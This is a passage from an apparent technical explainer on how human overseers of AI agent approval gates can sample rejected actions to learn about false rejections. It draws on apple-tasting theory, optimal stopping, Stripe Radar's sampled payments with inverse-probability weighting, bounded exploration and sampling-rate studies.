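An overseer who explores will still make mistakes while learning. Computer scientists study how many mistakes a learner makes in a problem called apple tasting. The learner sees apples one at a time and either tastes or discards each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out the quality only of the apples it tastes. The overseer's feedback is one-sided in the same way, because only approved actions have outcomes to observe.

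*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) begins with a learner who knows that one rule from a given set sorts every apple correctly but doesn't know which rule it is. The paper shows that the number of mistakes even the best learner must expect over T apples, in the worst case, follows one of only three patterns: it stays below a constant, grows in proportion to the square root of T, or grows in proportion to T. If the learner saw the quality of every apple, the square-root case would disappear.

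Two of their examples, restated for an approval gate, show where the square root comes from. Suppose an agent could propose endlessly many kinds of action and exactly one kind is harmful. The overseer can approve everything until something goes wrong and then block that kind, making one mistake in total. If instead exactly one kind is acceptable, one mistake would again be enough with full feedback. With one-sided feedback, the overseer has to approve harmful actions to search for the acceptable kind, or else risk rejecting it every time it comes up. Under the best compromise, mistakes grow with √T. Ignoring constants, that is about 100 mistakes in 10,000 actions and 1,000 in a million, so the total keeps rising even though the rate per action falls.

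Real outcomes are noisier, because two actions with identical records can turn out differently. The usual measure for noisy outcomes is regret, the learner's total shortfall against the best fixed rule in hindsight. Raman and colleagues show that, for any set of rules that can be learned at all, regret also grows roughly as √T. This is almost the same rate as with full feedback, so one-sided feedback need not add much regret for a learner that explores well. If a gate wrongly rejects 1% of all actions and never explores, its regret grows in proportion to T, and it will eventually do worse than any learner with a square-root rate.

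*Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021) places the problem in a wider family of problems that theorists class as trivial, easy, hard or hopeless. Apple tasting is classed as easy, which means only that a good method keeps regret from growing faster than √T. The paper's version also allows one kind of mistake to be worse than the other, which is more realistic for an approval gate.

Choosing the order of the cases can reduce mistakes. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026), the learner sees all the apples at the start and picks which to judge next. If some rule sorts them perfectly, a fourth growth rate becomes possible, in which mistakes rise no faster than the logarithm of the number of apples. An overseer with a backlog of rejected requests that can wait could similarly test the most informative ones first. When outcomes are noisy, however, mistakes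 again grow roughly with the square root of the number of cases.

### The value of one trial

These growth rates describe the long run, but whether to approve the next borderline action depends on how much it could help or hurt and how the overseer would use the result.

Let B be the benefit if an approved action goes well, H the harm if it goes badly, and p the chance that it goes well. We measure both amounts against what happens after a rejection. If the agent usually finds another way, B may be only the time that the detour takes. Approving is better than rejecting on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which is the same as

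p > H / (H + B).

The right-hand side, c, is 0.5 if the harm equals the benefit, as in the trust game. The bank that needed 70% of its loans repaid has c = 0.7, so a default costs it about 2.3 times what a repaid loan earns.

Wei divides every amount by H + B, so that an approval is worth 1 − c if it goes well and −c if it goes badly, while a rejection is worth 0. The overseer doesn't know p and describes it with a beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each value of p is. Two numbers determine the curve: n, the number of observations, and s, the number that went well. The overseer's estimate of p is s/n. Each approval adds one to n, and a success also adds one to s, but a rejection changes neither. The counts can include imaginary observations that represent earlier beliefs. For example, one success in two imaginary observations represents an overseer who has seen nothing yet and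 considers every value of p equally likely.

In this example, a kind of action has a benefit of €20 and a harm of €30, so c = 0.6 and one unit of payoff is €50. The discount factor, γ, is 0.95, so each future case counts 5% less than the one before it. After one success in two cases, the estimated success rate is 0.5, and approving the next action has an expected payoff of −0.1, a loss of €5. An overseer who considered only that action would reject it.

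But if the action goes well, the estimate rises to 2/3, which is above c, and the overseer can approve this kind of action from then on. Each later approval is worth 0.067 on average, and the discounted total is 0.067 / (1 − 0.95) = 1.333. If the action goes badly, the overseer returns to rejecting and loses nothing further. The value of the trial is therefore

−0.1 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 1.333 = 0.53,

or about €27.

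After ten successes in twenty trials, the estimate is still 0.5, but one more success would raise it only to 0.52. Although the harm and the benefit are the same as before, the overseer would now reject the next action whatever the result, so a single trial is worth −0.1.

These one-step values are lower bounds because they assume that the overseer decides permanently after one outcome, and an overseer who can keep observing outcomes can do better. For example, an overseer who starts from one success in two could approve a second action if the first goes well, and approve permanently only if both do. This plan is worth 0.83. If the overseer starts from two successes in four, one more success would raise the estimate only to the break-even point of 0.6, so the one-step value is −0.1. A plan that continues after one success and approves permanently after two is worth 0.26.

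| Record so far | Estimate | Value if the overseer decides for good after one trial | Value if the overseer can keep testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 success in 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 | At least 0.83 |
| 2 successes in 4 | 0.50 | −0.10 | At least 0.26 |
| 10 successes in 20 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0 (testing is not worth starting) |

In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) give a similar warning about looking only one step ahead. In their example, a player holds a prize of 10 and can open one or both of two boxes for 1 each, keeping only the best prize. One box has an even chance of containing 14, and the other has a one-in-five chance of containing 18. The first looks better if the player can open only one, but starting with the second gives 11.4 on average instead of 11.3. In other examples, the loss from looking one step ahead can be arbitrarily large.

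The Gittins index of an uncertain option is the guaranteed reward that would be equally attractive. In the approval problem, it is the value of c at which approving another trial is as good as rejecting it. After one success in two trials, that value is about 0.65 by the one-step calculation, so another trial is worthwhile even if the harm is 1.8 times the benefit. The true index is higher because the overseer can keep testing.

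### When exploration should stop

Wei finds the best plan of any length with a recursion, a formula that defines the value of each record in terms of the records that could follow it:

V(n, s) = max{ 0, s/n − c + γ [ (s/n) V(n+1, s+1) + (1 − s/n) V(n+1, s) ] }.

The 0 is the value of rejecting. The rest is the value of approving, which is the expected payoff now plus the discounted value of the record after a success or a failure, each weighted by its probability. One solves the recursion backwards from a large n, where the estimate is almost exact. Wei did this from n = 1,000 in less than a second on a laptop.

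This is an optimal-stopping problem. A rejection leaves n and s unchanged, so the overseer has the same reason to reject the next case. In this model, one rejection therefore means rejecting that kind of action for good. Wei proves that the best policy approves every case until the record falls into a stopping region and rejects every case afterwards.

The cutoff rises toward c as evidence accumulates. When the record is short, actions with estimates well below c are worth approving, because a few good results could change the decision. Wei notes that this is unfair in its own way, because the people who come first get the benefit of the doubt. With an approval gate, the people affected by the first trials would also bear more of the risk.

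Even the best policy sometimes stops testing too soon. In the example with one success in two, it stops if the first trial goes badly, so it has a 10% chance of permanently rejecting a kind of action that goes well 90% of the time. This looks the same in the log as the lock-in that Kilbertus and colleagues describe, but here the overseer has accepted the risk because further tests are expected to do more harm than good.

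This policy approves every case while testing continues, rather than selecting some at random. That makes sense if all the cases are alike and each result arrives before the next decision. But an approval gate handles many kinds of action, and some harm takes weeks to appear. If an overseer let all 400 actions rejected each week run while waiting for the first results, they could do considerable damage before anyone knew to stop. Approving only a small random share limits that damage.

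Wei's second theorem drops the discount and applies to policies that maximize the average payoff over an endless series of cases. These policies approve with positive probability whatever the record is. A failed trial does a fixed amount of harm, which shrinks to nothing when averaged over infinitely many cases, while a wrong rule affects the average forever.

However, an overseer can't use the theorem to decide how large the approval probability should be. The theorem doesn't distinguish between approving every action and approving one in a million. No finite amount of harm changes the long-run average, so a policy that began with a million disastrous approvals could still count as optimal. The theorem is a good reason not to treat any rejection as permanent, but it can't be used to decide how much harm to accept.

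### Agents that are replaced every few months

Discounting suits an approval gate better, because what an overseer learns about an agent goes out of date. We can read a discount factor of 0.95 as a 5% chance after each case that the lesson becomes useless before the next one, so the lesson lasts for 20 cases on average. If developers replace an agent every three months and it proposes a given kind of action ten times a week, the lesson lasts for about 130 cases, so the factor is about 0.992. If it proposes the action once a week, the lesson lasts for 13 cases, and the factor is about 0.92.

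A rough version of the one-step calculation needs no discount factor. After one success in two, with c = 0.6, the trial has an expected loss of 0.1 and a 50% chance of leading to later approvals with an expected gain of 0.067 each. The total expected gain exceeds the loss if more than three similar cases will follow. A first trial is therefore worthwhile even for fairly rare actions, unless the developers are about to replace the agent.

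The number of later cases also determines when to stop testing. After ten successes in twenty trials, further tests are not worth starting if only about 20 cases lie ahead. If 5,000 cases lie ahead, 50 more trials would lose about 5 units on average and gain roughly 30, because there is still a fair chance that the true success rate is above 0.6. An overseer should therefore test common kinds of action much longer than rare ones.

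The same reasoning applies to the earlier choice between a gate whose rejections are 10% harmful and one whose rejections are 60% harmful. If c is still 0.6 and all 400 weekly rejections are low-stakes and alike, 20 trials lose about 4 units on average when 60% of rejections are harmful. When 10% are harmful, the trials gain about 6 units on average, and approving all 400 rejections the following week gains another 120. Even if the overseer counts only that following week, the trials are worth running if there is more than about a 3% chance that the gate blocks mostly acceptable actions.

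In Wei's model, p never changes, but in practice it can change when the agent or the system it works on does. A new version of an agent may choose which files to delete more carefully than the last one, or a team may start keeping important notes in a folder that used to be disposable. The old record deserves less weight after such a change, though some evidence still applies when an agent is replaced. For example, the build will probably still recreate its own files, whichever agent deletes them.

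One simple adjustment is to halve both n and s whenever a new version arrives. After two replacements, ten successes in twenty trials count as two and a half in five. The estimate is still 0.5, but a plan of up to two trials is now worth 0.12 instead of nothing. Because drift gives exploring value again, it makes sense for an overseer to reopen old rejections from time to time. But drift also shortens the useful life of what the overseer learns. If a system changes every few days, the results of a trial may be out of date before anyone can use them.

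People may not notice when a rejection needs to be reconsidered. Liu et al. (2025) cite experiments in which learners who had come to avoid some options needlessly often missed later changes in which options were rewarded, because they had stopped trying the ones that changed. An overseer would do better to schedule new trials in advance than to wait for signs of change.

### Harm to one person and benefit to another

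The weakest part of the calculation is c, because it puts harm and benefit on one scale even when they fall on different people. Wei allows c to include the stakes of both the decision-maker and the person affected, but acknowledges that the affected person's stakes are harder to measure. For example, a lender knows what a default costs it, but not how much a ruined credit record harms the borrower.

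Suppose an agent wants to send routine emails to customers. A good email saves the company €4 of staff time. A bad one costs the company €1 and the customer €15. If the company counts only its own loss, c is 1/5, or 0.2. If it counts the customer's loss too, c is 16/20, or 0.8. With an estimated success rate of 70%, the company would approve every email if it counted only its own loss, but would need a reason to approve even one as a test if it also counted the customer's. The evidence is the same in both cases, so better data about p can't settle the disagreement.

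An overseer could give extra weight to harm that falls on outsiders. If the harm and the benefit have equal monetary value, weighting the harm three times as heavily raises c from 0.5 to 0.75, and weighting it nine times as heavily raises c to 0.9. Trying several weights shows how much the decision depends on the weight chosen. A trial that is worthwhile at every weight the overseer considers reasonable is easier to defend than one that is worthwhile only at a low weight.

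Giving harm extra weight doesn't solve the problem, because with enough later cases a trial has positive expected value at almost any ratio of harm to benefit. Suppose the harm is 19 times the benefit, so that c = 0.95, and the overseer starts out treating every value of p as equally likely. The overseer plans to approve up to 50 actions, stop at the first failure, and approve this kind of action permanently if all 50 go well. On the overseer's own beliefs, there is a 98% chance that the plan ends with somebody harmed and the gate rejecting the action again. Yet the plan has positive expected value once about 1,300 later cases would follow, because if the action does turn out to be safe and useful, every one of those cases benefits.

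The arithmetic is correct, but the customer who receives the bad email gets none of the later savings. Adding up the gains and losses treats that customer's loss as offset by small conveniences to other people. An overseer who rejects that trade needs to set a separate limit on the harm, such as a harm budget, and decide who compensates the customer.

The calculation is more reliable when the same person stands to gain and to lose. If a developer's agent proposes deleting old build files in a project that nobody else uses, the developer gets the saved time and also suffers any harm from a wrong deletion. The overseer can ask the developer how many minutes of saved work would make up for one lost folder, and work out c from the answer.

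## Which rejected actions should be let through, and how often?

The calculations so far mostly treated a week's rejected actions as alike. A real gate rejects some actions narrowly and others by a wide margin, so an overseer running trials must choose an approval probability for each one. The fullest public account of such a choice comes from Stripe, whose fraud system, Radar, scores every card payment for risk and blocks those that score too high.

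### Stripe's sampled payments

In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* (2018), Michael Manapat, then a manager of a product group at Stripe, explains why the company lets some suspected fraud through. He describes a team that trains a model on payments from January to September 2013 and tests it on October's payments, leaving out November and December because cardholders can take two months to notice and dispute a fraudulent charge. The team then starts blocking every payment with a score above 50.

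A year later, the team trains a new model the same way, and it performs much worse, both in testing and in use. The old model had been blocking the payments that the new one needed to learn from. Fraudsters also change their tactics, but Manapat says this doesn't explain such a large drop.

Stripe's first remedy was to let through a random 5% of the payments it would have blocked. Manapat illustrates the result with figures he calls fake.

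| | Score below 50 | Score above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Payments allowed | 900,000 | 5,000 |
| Legitimate | 890,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Outcome unknown | 0 | 95,000 |

Stripe allows one in 20 of the payments that score above 50, so each one it allows represents 20. The 4,000 fraudulent payments in the sample therefore represent 80,000. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments scored below the cutoff, so the estimated total is 90,000. Blocking everything above 50 catches 80,000 of the 90,000, or 89%.

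The sample also measures false rejections. Its 1,000 legitimate payments represent 20,000 legitimate payments above the cutoff. These make up a fifth of the payments the rule would block and about 2.2% of all legitimate payments.

Real payments contain much less fraud than this. Stripe's *How we built it* puts fraud at roughly one payment in 1,000 and says that Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. If both figures describe the same traffic, at least about half of the payments Radar blocks are legitimate. False rejections can be a tiny share of all traffic and still be a large share of what a gate rejects.

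Approving 5% of rejected payments regardless of score is wasteful, because Stripe learns little by allowing a payment with a score of 100, which is almost certainly fraud. It learns more from a payment with a score of 51, which could be fraudulent or legitimate. Manapat imagines a risk team that permits $10,000 a month in fraud losses to evaluate the model, and he would spend most of it on payments near the cutoff. Stripe therefore switched to an approval probability that falls as the score rises, to perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 at a score of 100.

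### Inverse-probability weighting

When actions have different approval probabilities, their outcomes need different weights. Inverse-probability weighting counts an outcome 1/p times if the action had an approval probability of p. Manapat's slides illustrate this with a log of six payments, with the weights in the last column.

| Payment | Score | Approval probability | Decision without sampling | Actual decision | Outcome | Weight |
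|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | Allow | Allow | Legitimate | 1 |
| 2 | 45 | 1 | Allow | Allow | Fraud | 1 |
| 3 | 55 | 0.30 | Block | Block | Unknown | None |
| 4 | 65 | 0.20 | Block | Allow | Fraud | 5 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.0005 | Block | Block | Unknown | None |
| 6 | 60 | 0.25 | Block | Allow | Legitimate | 4 |

An action enters the record with probability p and counts 1/p times when it does, so its average contribution is p × 1/p = 1 for any p above zero. On average, the weighted record therefore matches the one the overseer would have had by approving every action whose p is above zero.

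Lenders who reweight past loans have to estimate how likely each loan was to be approved, but an overseer who sets the approval probabilities and has a machine make the random draw knows them exactly. A reviewer's private knowledge can't bias the result because it doesn't affect the draw.

An analyst can also evaluate cutoffs that Stripe never used with the same log. With a cutoff of 50, the payments blocked would have a total weight of 9, of which 5 is fraud. All the fraud in the log has a total weight of 6, so this cutoff would catch 5/6 of it.

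| Cutoff | Weight above the cutoff | Fraudulent weight above it | Share of blocked payments that are fraud | Share of all fraud blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 6 | 60% | 100% |
| 50 | 9 | 5 | 56% | 83% |
| 62 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 83% |

In this log of six payments, raising the cutoff from 50 to 62 would release legitimate payments without releasing any fraud. Six payments are too few to justify changing a policy, but the same calculation works on a log of millions. Manapat points out that an ordinary A/B test compares only the versions a company runs, whereas the company can use a log like this to test any number of new models and cutoffs. Stripe also uses the weights to train new models, so a sampled payment with a 5% approval probability counts as 20 training examples.

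The method also evaluates only one decision at a time. An agent's overseer can't use it to learn how a whole session would have gone under a looser gate, because the rest of the session ran under the existing one.

### What to log

For each payment, Stripe logs an identifier, the score, the approval probability, the decision it would have made without sampling and the decision it made. An overseer of an agent should also keep everything the gate read, the versions of the gate and the agent, and the random number. The system has to record the approval probability at the time of the draw, because recomputing it later with a retrained gate will produce the wrong weights.

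The log should also distinguish sampled approvals from cases in which a user overruled the gate, because the probability of a user doing so is unknown. It needs a date after which an action with no reported harm counts as harmless. Stripe waits about 60 days. For a deleted build file, waiting until the next build may be enough, but a deleted archive might need a year.

The code that makes the random draw should have its own test. Manapat describes the rule correctly in the talk, but the sample code on the slides reverses the comparison, so it would block a payment with the probability intended for allowing it. That code would let through 99.95% of payments with a score of 100. An approval gate with the same mistake would let through nearly all of the actions it rated most dangerous.

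Manapat also warns that the weighted sums depend on events being independent. A fraudster may try one card ten times, and those attempts aren't independent, so he recommends a single random draw for the whole checkout session. Similarly, an agent that retries a blocked action needs one draw that covers all its attempts.

### Small probabilities and noisy estimates

Weighted estimates are correct on average, but a single estimate can be far off. Suppose a gate rejects 100 harmful actions and each has an approval probability of one in 10,000. There is a 99% chance that none of them runs and the estimate is zero. Otherwise, probably just one runs, and the estimate is 10,000. The average is the correct 100, but no single estimate can be close to that.

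Stripe ran into this problem when it plotted its model's performance over a rolling 90-day window. The line jumped whenever a single payment with a weight of 10,000 entered or left the window.

Each harmful action with approval probability p adds (1 − p)/p to the variance of the estimated number of harmful actions, which is 19 at 5%, 99 at 1% and 9,999 at one in 10,000. In Manapat's invented example, 80,000 fraudulent payments at 5% give a standard error of about 1,230, less than 2% of the total. In the weekly example of 400 rejections, if 240 are harmful, the same 5% gives a standard error of 68, or 28% of the total. A sampling rate that is high enough for a payments company can therefore be too low for one team's gate.

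Manapat suggests bootstrapping to put error bars on an estimate. The analyst draws rows from the log at random, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original, recalculates the estimate, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times to see how much the answer varies. But bootstrapping can only reuse outcomes that are in the log. In the example with 100 harmful actions, the log usually contains none of them, so every repetition gives zero and the estimate looks certain. An overseer would do better to avoid tiny approval probabilities, either by raising them until a few of these actions are likely to be approved or by setting them to zero and accepting that the outcomes will remain unknown.

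### Bounded exploration

Stripe's curve never reaches zero, but *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2025) proposes a lower limit on scores, below which the decision-maker samples nothing. The paper studies lenders and employers who score each applicant, where higher is better, and accept everyone above a cutoff. They accept applicants between the limit and the cutoff with probability ε.

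Both the limit and ε change as results arrive. The decision-maker keeps an estimate of how scores are distributed among unqualified applicants and chooses a reference point in that distribution, such as the median. If F is the estimated share of unqualified applicants who score below a given value, the limit satisfies

F(limit) = 2F(reference point) − F(cutoff).

This places as many unqualified applicants between the limit and the reference point as between the reference point and the cutoff. For example, if 80% of unqualified applicants score below the cutoff and the reference point is their median score, the limit is at the 20th percentile, because 2 × 50 − 80 = 20. If the reference point is the 60th percentile instead, the limit rises to the 40th, so the decision-maker explores less far below the cutoff.

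After each batch of outcomes, the decision-maker looks at the unqualified applicants it accepted between the limit and the cutoff. If the estimate is right, about half of them scored below the reference point. If more than half did, the decision-maker lowers the reference point and recalculates the cutoff and the limit. It corrects the estimate for qualified applicants in a similar way.

The probability ε can decline on a fixed schedule. It can also depend on how far the number of mistakes differs from what the estimates predict, so that the decision-maker explores less as the difference shrinks.

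Accepted applicants above the cutoff greatly outnumber the sampled ones, and Yang and colleagues also have to correct for this. Stripe handles the same kind of imbalance by giving sampled payments more weight. Yang and colleagues instead keep each applicant above the cutoff in the data with probability ε and ignore the rest when updating the estimates. If ε is 5%, they ignore about 19 of every 20 of these applicants.

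The paper's first theorem shows that a decision-maker who learns only from applicants above the cutoff will overestimate the scores of both groups, however long it waits. This can push the cutoff too high. If the decision-maker samples from everyone below the cutoff, the estimates converge to the true values. A second theorem shows that they also converge when it samples only down to the limit, and that each update moves them in the right direction on average.

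The second theorem depends on strong assumptions. Each distribution has a single peak, and the decision-maker knows its shape and is wrong about only one number, such as its centre. The cutoff always lies between the two groups' reference points, and ε never reaches zero. Under these assumptions, the decision-maker can learn about applicants it never accepts, because it knows each distribution's shape and can infer the rest from the part it observes.

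An approval gate may well violate the theorem's assumptions. Suppose the lowest safety scores go both to dangerous commands and to harmless ones that contain the word "production". The harmless commands form a second peak far below the cutoff. Sampling above the limit would never reach them, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the estimates to be right.

A third theorem bounds how many more wrong decisions the method makes than someone who knew the true distributions from the start. The bound includes the mistakes made while exploring, and several of its other terms shrink as data accumulate. But it counts every wrong decision equally, so an overseer can't use it to predict how much damage exploration will do.

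### Does the limit help?

Yang and colleagues compared bounded exploration with two alternatives on simulated applicants. In one test, the average scores were 7 for unqualified applicants and 10 for qualified ones, and the decision-maker started with estimates one point too high. Without exploration, the decision-maker never corrected them. Sampling from all rejected applicants corrected them fastest, because it included the lowest scores. Bounded exploration also corrected them, but more slowly.

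Unlimited sampling also led to fewer wrong decisions in total. Bounded exploration did better only when the researchers weighted each mistake exponentially by its distance from the cutoff. The case for a limit therefore depends on mistakes far from the cutoff being much worse. This is plausible for some loans, but a gate's score may be high because harm is likely, not because it is severe. A gate could assign a 99% probability that deleting a draft was unwanted, even though the user could restore the draft in seconds.

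The researchers also replayed existing records as if applicants were arriving one at a time. One dataset contained 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, and the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000. Bounded exploration corrected most of the estimates, but the one for high-earning non-white people was still wrong at the end because the data included only 1,080 of them. When the researchers generated more records for this group, the estimate converged. The method also worked on 174,048 credit scores and on a newer census dataset of 1,664,500 people.

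In the census test, the researchers had to combine several facts about each person into one score. *Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2021), an earlier version of the work, reports that this reduced performance by about 5%. Most approval gates would lose more, since a single risk score can't distinguish a suspicious email from a suspicious deletion. An overseer could set separate limits for different kinds of action, but would then have fewer outcomes to learn from for each kind.

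As expected, with a deeper exploration limit, the decision-maker accepted more unqualified applicants early on but learned faster and eventually turned away fewer qualified ones.

### Where to sample

The simplest plan gives every case the same chance of being sampled. *Challenging Gradient Boosted Decision Trees with Tabular Transformers for Fraud Detection* (Krutikov, Kiriukhin and colleagues, 2024) describes a control group at the travel company Booking.com that is a small random sample of all traffic. The data need no weights, but much of the sample goes to cases the company would have allowed anyway. Stripe samples only the cases it would otherwise have blocked.

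Krutikov and colleagues also trained a model on tens of millions of records from outside the control group, then refined it on the control group alone. This model matched a standard one trained on all the control-group outcomes, while using noticeably fewer of them. Logs of rejected actions, which have no outcomes, might similarly reduce the number of sampled approvals an overseer needs.

To compare sampling plans, suppose a gate rejects 400 low-stakes actions a week, all with risk scores above 50. It estimates the chance of harm well except at the highest scores, where a crude rule makes its estimates far too high.

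| | Score 51–65 | Score 66–85 | Score 86–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected actions per week | 160 | 140 | 100 |
| Harmful, by the gate's estimate | 30% | 60% | 95% |
| Actually harmful | 30% | 60% | 50% |
| Average damage when harmful | €20 | €40 | €100 |

The overseer can afford about 20 trials a week and considers three plans.

| Plan | Approval probability in each band | Expected damage per week | False rejections with no chance of a trial |
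|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 5%, 5%, 5% | €466 | 0 |
| Near the cutoff only | 12.5%, 0%, 0% | €120 | 106 |
| Falling with the score | 9%, 3%, 1% | €237 | 0 |

Sampling near the cutoff does the least damage, and it is enough if the overseer only wants to know whether to raise the cutoff slightly. But it would never reveal the crude rule, which causes 50 false rejections a week among the actions the gate rates most likely to turn out badly. The falling plan runs about one of those actions a week. After ten weeks, about five of the ten trials would have turned out well, while the gate's estimate implies at most one.

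We can also work out how steeply the probabilities should fall. If the gate gives an action a probability q of doing harm, and the harm would be H, a trial costs qH on average. To estimate the number of false rejections as precisely as possible for a given expected cost, the overseer should make the approval probability proportional to

√((1 − q) / (qH)).

With the gate's estimates, the formula gives probabilities in the ratio 9 to 3.4 to 0.6, close to the falling plan. It supports Stripe's choice of a declining curve and implies that the probability should also fall as the possible damage grows.

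However, the benefit depends on the gate's estimates being right. If 95% of the highest-scoring actions were harmful, the falling plan would estimate the weekly number of false rejections with a standard error of 59, compared with 91 for a uniform plan that did the same expected damage. With the crude rule in place, the standard errors are 89 and 91, so the falling plan is hardly better. An overseer who suspects that a gate is badly wrong should therefore use a flatter curve, at least at first. Even with a trusted gate, low-stakes actions need a minimum probability of approval, because the formula gives almost no trials to actions scored as certain to do harm.

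### Sampling where the record is thin

The overseer may already know a lot about an action near the cutoff. If a type of action has succeeded in ten of twenty trials, the overseer learns much less from one more trial than if it had succeeded in one of two, although the estimated success rate is 50% in both cases. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty that more data would remove from random variation that would remain. It recommends exploring in proportion to uncertainty, partly because lenders have less data about people they used to exclude. In the paper's simulations of lending, this improved measures of fairness without reducing the lender's returns.

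*Thompson sampling* is one way to do this. Before each decision, the system draws a success rate at random from the range that is plausible given the record, and approves the action if that rate is high enough. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) suggests it for fraud systems, along with a rule that favours payments with a low expected cost or a very uncertain outcome.

Suppose an action is worth approving if its success rate is above 60%, and the overseer starts by treating every rate as equally likely. Thompson sampling then approves the next action 35% of the time after one success in two trials, 17% after ten in twenty, and about 2% after fifty in a hundred. These probabilities are high for a gate meant to block harm, but an overseer could divide them all by ten and still concentrate the trials on the least familiar actions. The system has to log the resulting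 probability, as with any other plan.

Some uncertainty-based rules approve whichever action has the best optimistic estimate, without a random draw. Their results are harder to use because an action the rule would never choose has an approval probability of zero, and no weighting of the observed outcomes can correct for its absence.

A classifier trained on approved actions may assign high confidence to wrong predictions about actions unlike any in its training data, so its confidence is a poor measure of uncertainty. The number of observed outcomes for each kind of action is a cruder measure, but it shows which kinds have never been tested.

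Random selection also treats similar cases differently. Lee and colleagues warn that this could breach discrimination law in lending or hiring, and that customers may consider it unfair even where it is legal. With an approval gate, two employees could make the same request and the agent could carry it out for only one of them.

Whether to sample riskier cases more or less often depends on which decision reveals the outcome. Insurers learn whether a claim is fraudulent by investigating it, and they usually investigate the most suspicious claims. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that this can teach them the wrong signs of fraud, and recommends selecting claims at random, with a higher probability for more suspicious ones. Investigating an innocent claimant does little harm, so the probability can reasonably rise with the risk. With an approval gate, the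 outcome is revealed only if the risky action runs, so the probability of approval should usually fall as the risk rises.

### Trying a smaller version first

An overseer can sometimes choose an option between running an action in full and rejecting it. Yang and colleagues suggest intermediate actions, such as a small loan before a large one or an internship before a permanent job. These do less harm when they go wrong, but they are also less informative, because someone who repays a small loan might still default on a large one.

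Many agent actions have a smaller version too.

| Rejected action | Smaller version | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Emailing 500 customers | Emailing five of them | A complaint that only one customer in 100 would make |
| Deleting a folder | Moving it to a place from which anyone can restore it | A need for the folder after the final deletion |
| Editing a shared document | Suggesting the edit to its owner | Confusion among people who never see suggestions |
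| Changing a setting on every server | Changing it on one server | Problems that appear only when all of them change |

Unlike a sandbox test, these trials involve real people and systems. If the overseer wants to generalise from them, they still need to select actions at random and record each action's probability of selection.

A successful small trial is weaker evidence that an action is acceptable than a successful full one. Suppose half of a certain kind of action is acceptable, acceptable actions always pass the small trial, and harmful ones pass half the time. A pass then raises the chance that the action is acceptable from 50% to only 67%. The overall pass rate, 75%, overstates the share of actions that are acceptable. That share is (0.75 − g) / (1 − g), where g is the chance that a harmful action passes, which gives 50% here. To estimate g, the overseer would have to follow some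 of the successful small trials with the full action.

Yang and colleagues studied the trade-off with a model in which a lender explores in one period and uses what it learned in the next. They prove that, if scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, small loans lead to a less accurate cutoff on average than full loans do. They also give a condition under which small loans still have a lower total cost, when the lender explores everyone between the limit and the cutoff:

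(1 − N₂/N₁)(uB − (1 − u)M) ≥ (1 − g)ub.

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two periods, and u is the share who are unqualified. B is the loss on a bad full loan, b the loss on a bad small loan, and M the cost of turning away a good applicant. As before, g is the chance that an unqualified applicant repays the small loan.

A high g makes the condition easier to meet only because fewer small loans go bad. The paper says it helps by making the small loan better at identifying unqualified applicants, but by the paper's own definition, a high g makes the small loan worse at this.

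When bad loans are the larger concern, so that uB exceeds (1 − u)M, the condition can hold only if fewer applicants arrive in the second period than in the first. An approval gate usually has the reverse, with many more decisions ahead than trials. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary. In tests on census and credit data with 500 applicants in each period, it did not hold, yet small loans still cost less in total. If thousands of similar actions will follow, a few full trials may be worth the extra damage because they show sooner whether such actions should be approved.

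### How many trials are enough?

*From Relevance to Execution Utility* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested different sampling rates on a gate for language-model agents. The gate predicts whether an agent will make any progress on a task with a given set of instructions and tools, and skips the run if it predicts none. A wrong approval wastes computing time but does no other harm. The data were 288 runs on 72 tasks, with about 30% of the tasks reserved for testing. When the gate would have skipped a run, the researchers revealed the run's result with a fixed probability and let the gate learn from it.

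| Share of skipped runs revealed | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.557 | 0.582 | 0.591 | 0.608 | 0.674 | 0.745 |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so the gate learned very little from its own approvals. Revealing 5% of the skipped runs recovered about an eighth of what it was missing, and revealing 20% recovered about a quarter. Results varied so much between repetitions that He and colleagues don't claim a difference between neighbouring rates. They also didn't count the cost of the extra runs.

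The small gain at 5% doesn't show that 5% is too low in general. The test set had only about 86 runs, so 5% of the skipped runs was probably about three. A busy gate could get hundreds of outcomes at the same rate.

*JUBILEE* (Prado, de Jesus and colleagues, 2026) estimates what exploration costs in a simulation of debt collection. Each simulated world had a million loans, and the collector could contact borrowers by text, app message, phone or home visit and offer a discount. Its score was the balance recovered, less the discount the borrower was first offered. When the collector made 8% of its eligible decisions at random, its score fell by 0.57% ($1.66 per decision) in one version of the simulation and 0.49% ($1.41 per decision) in another.

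Prado and colleagues say that this isn't the economic cost of exploration. The score leaves out the cost of contacting borrowers, the effects on their welfare and the value of what the collector learns. It can also be a poor guide to cash. Home visits came last among four policies on the score but first on simulated cash, and the researchers didn't measure what exploration cost in cash. The random decisions were also ordinary ones, such as phoning a borrower instead of sending a text. An overseer samples actions that the gate predicts will do harm, so the loss could be much higher than half a percent.

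In some runs of the simulation, the collector's choices depended on facts about borrowers that weren't in the log. In those runs, estimates from the ordinary log undervalued home visits by about a fifth, and their 90% intervals contained the true value in only 2 of 20 runs in both versions. Estimates from the random decisions didn't have this error, and their intervals contained the true value in 17 of 20 runs in one version and 19 of 20 in the other.

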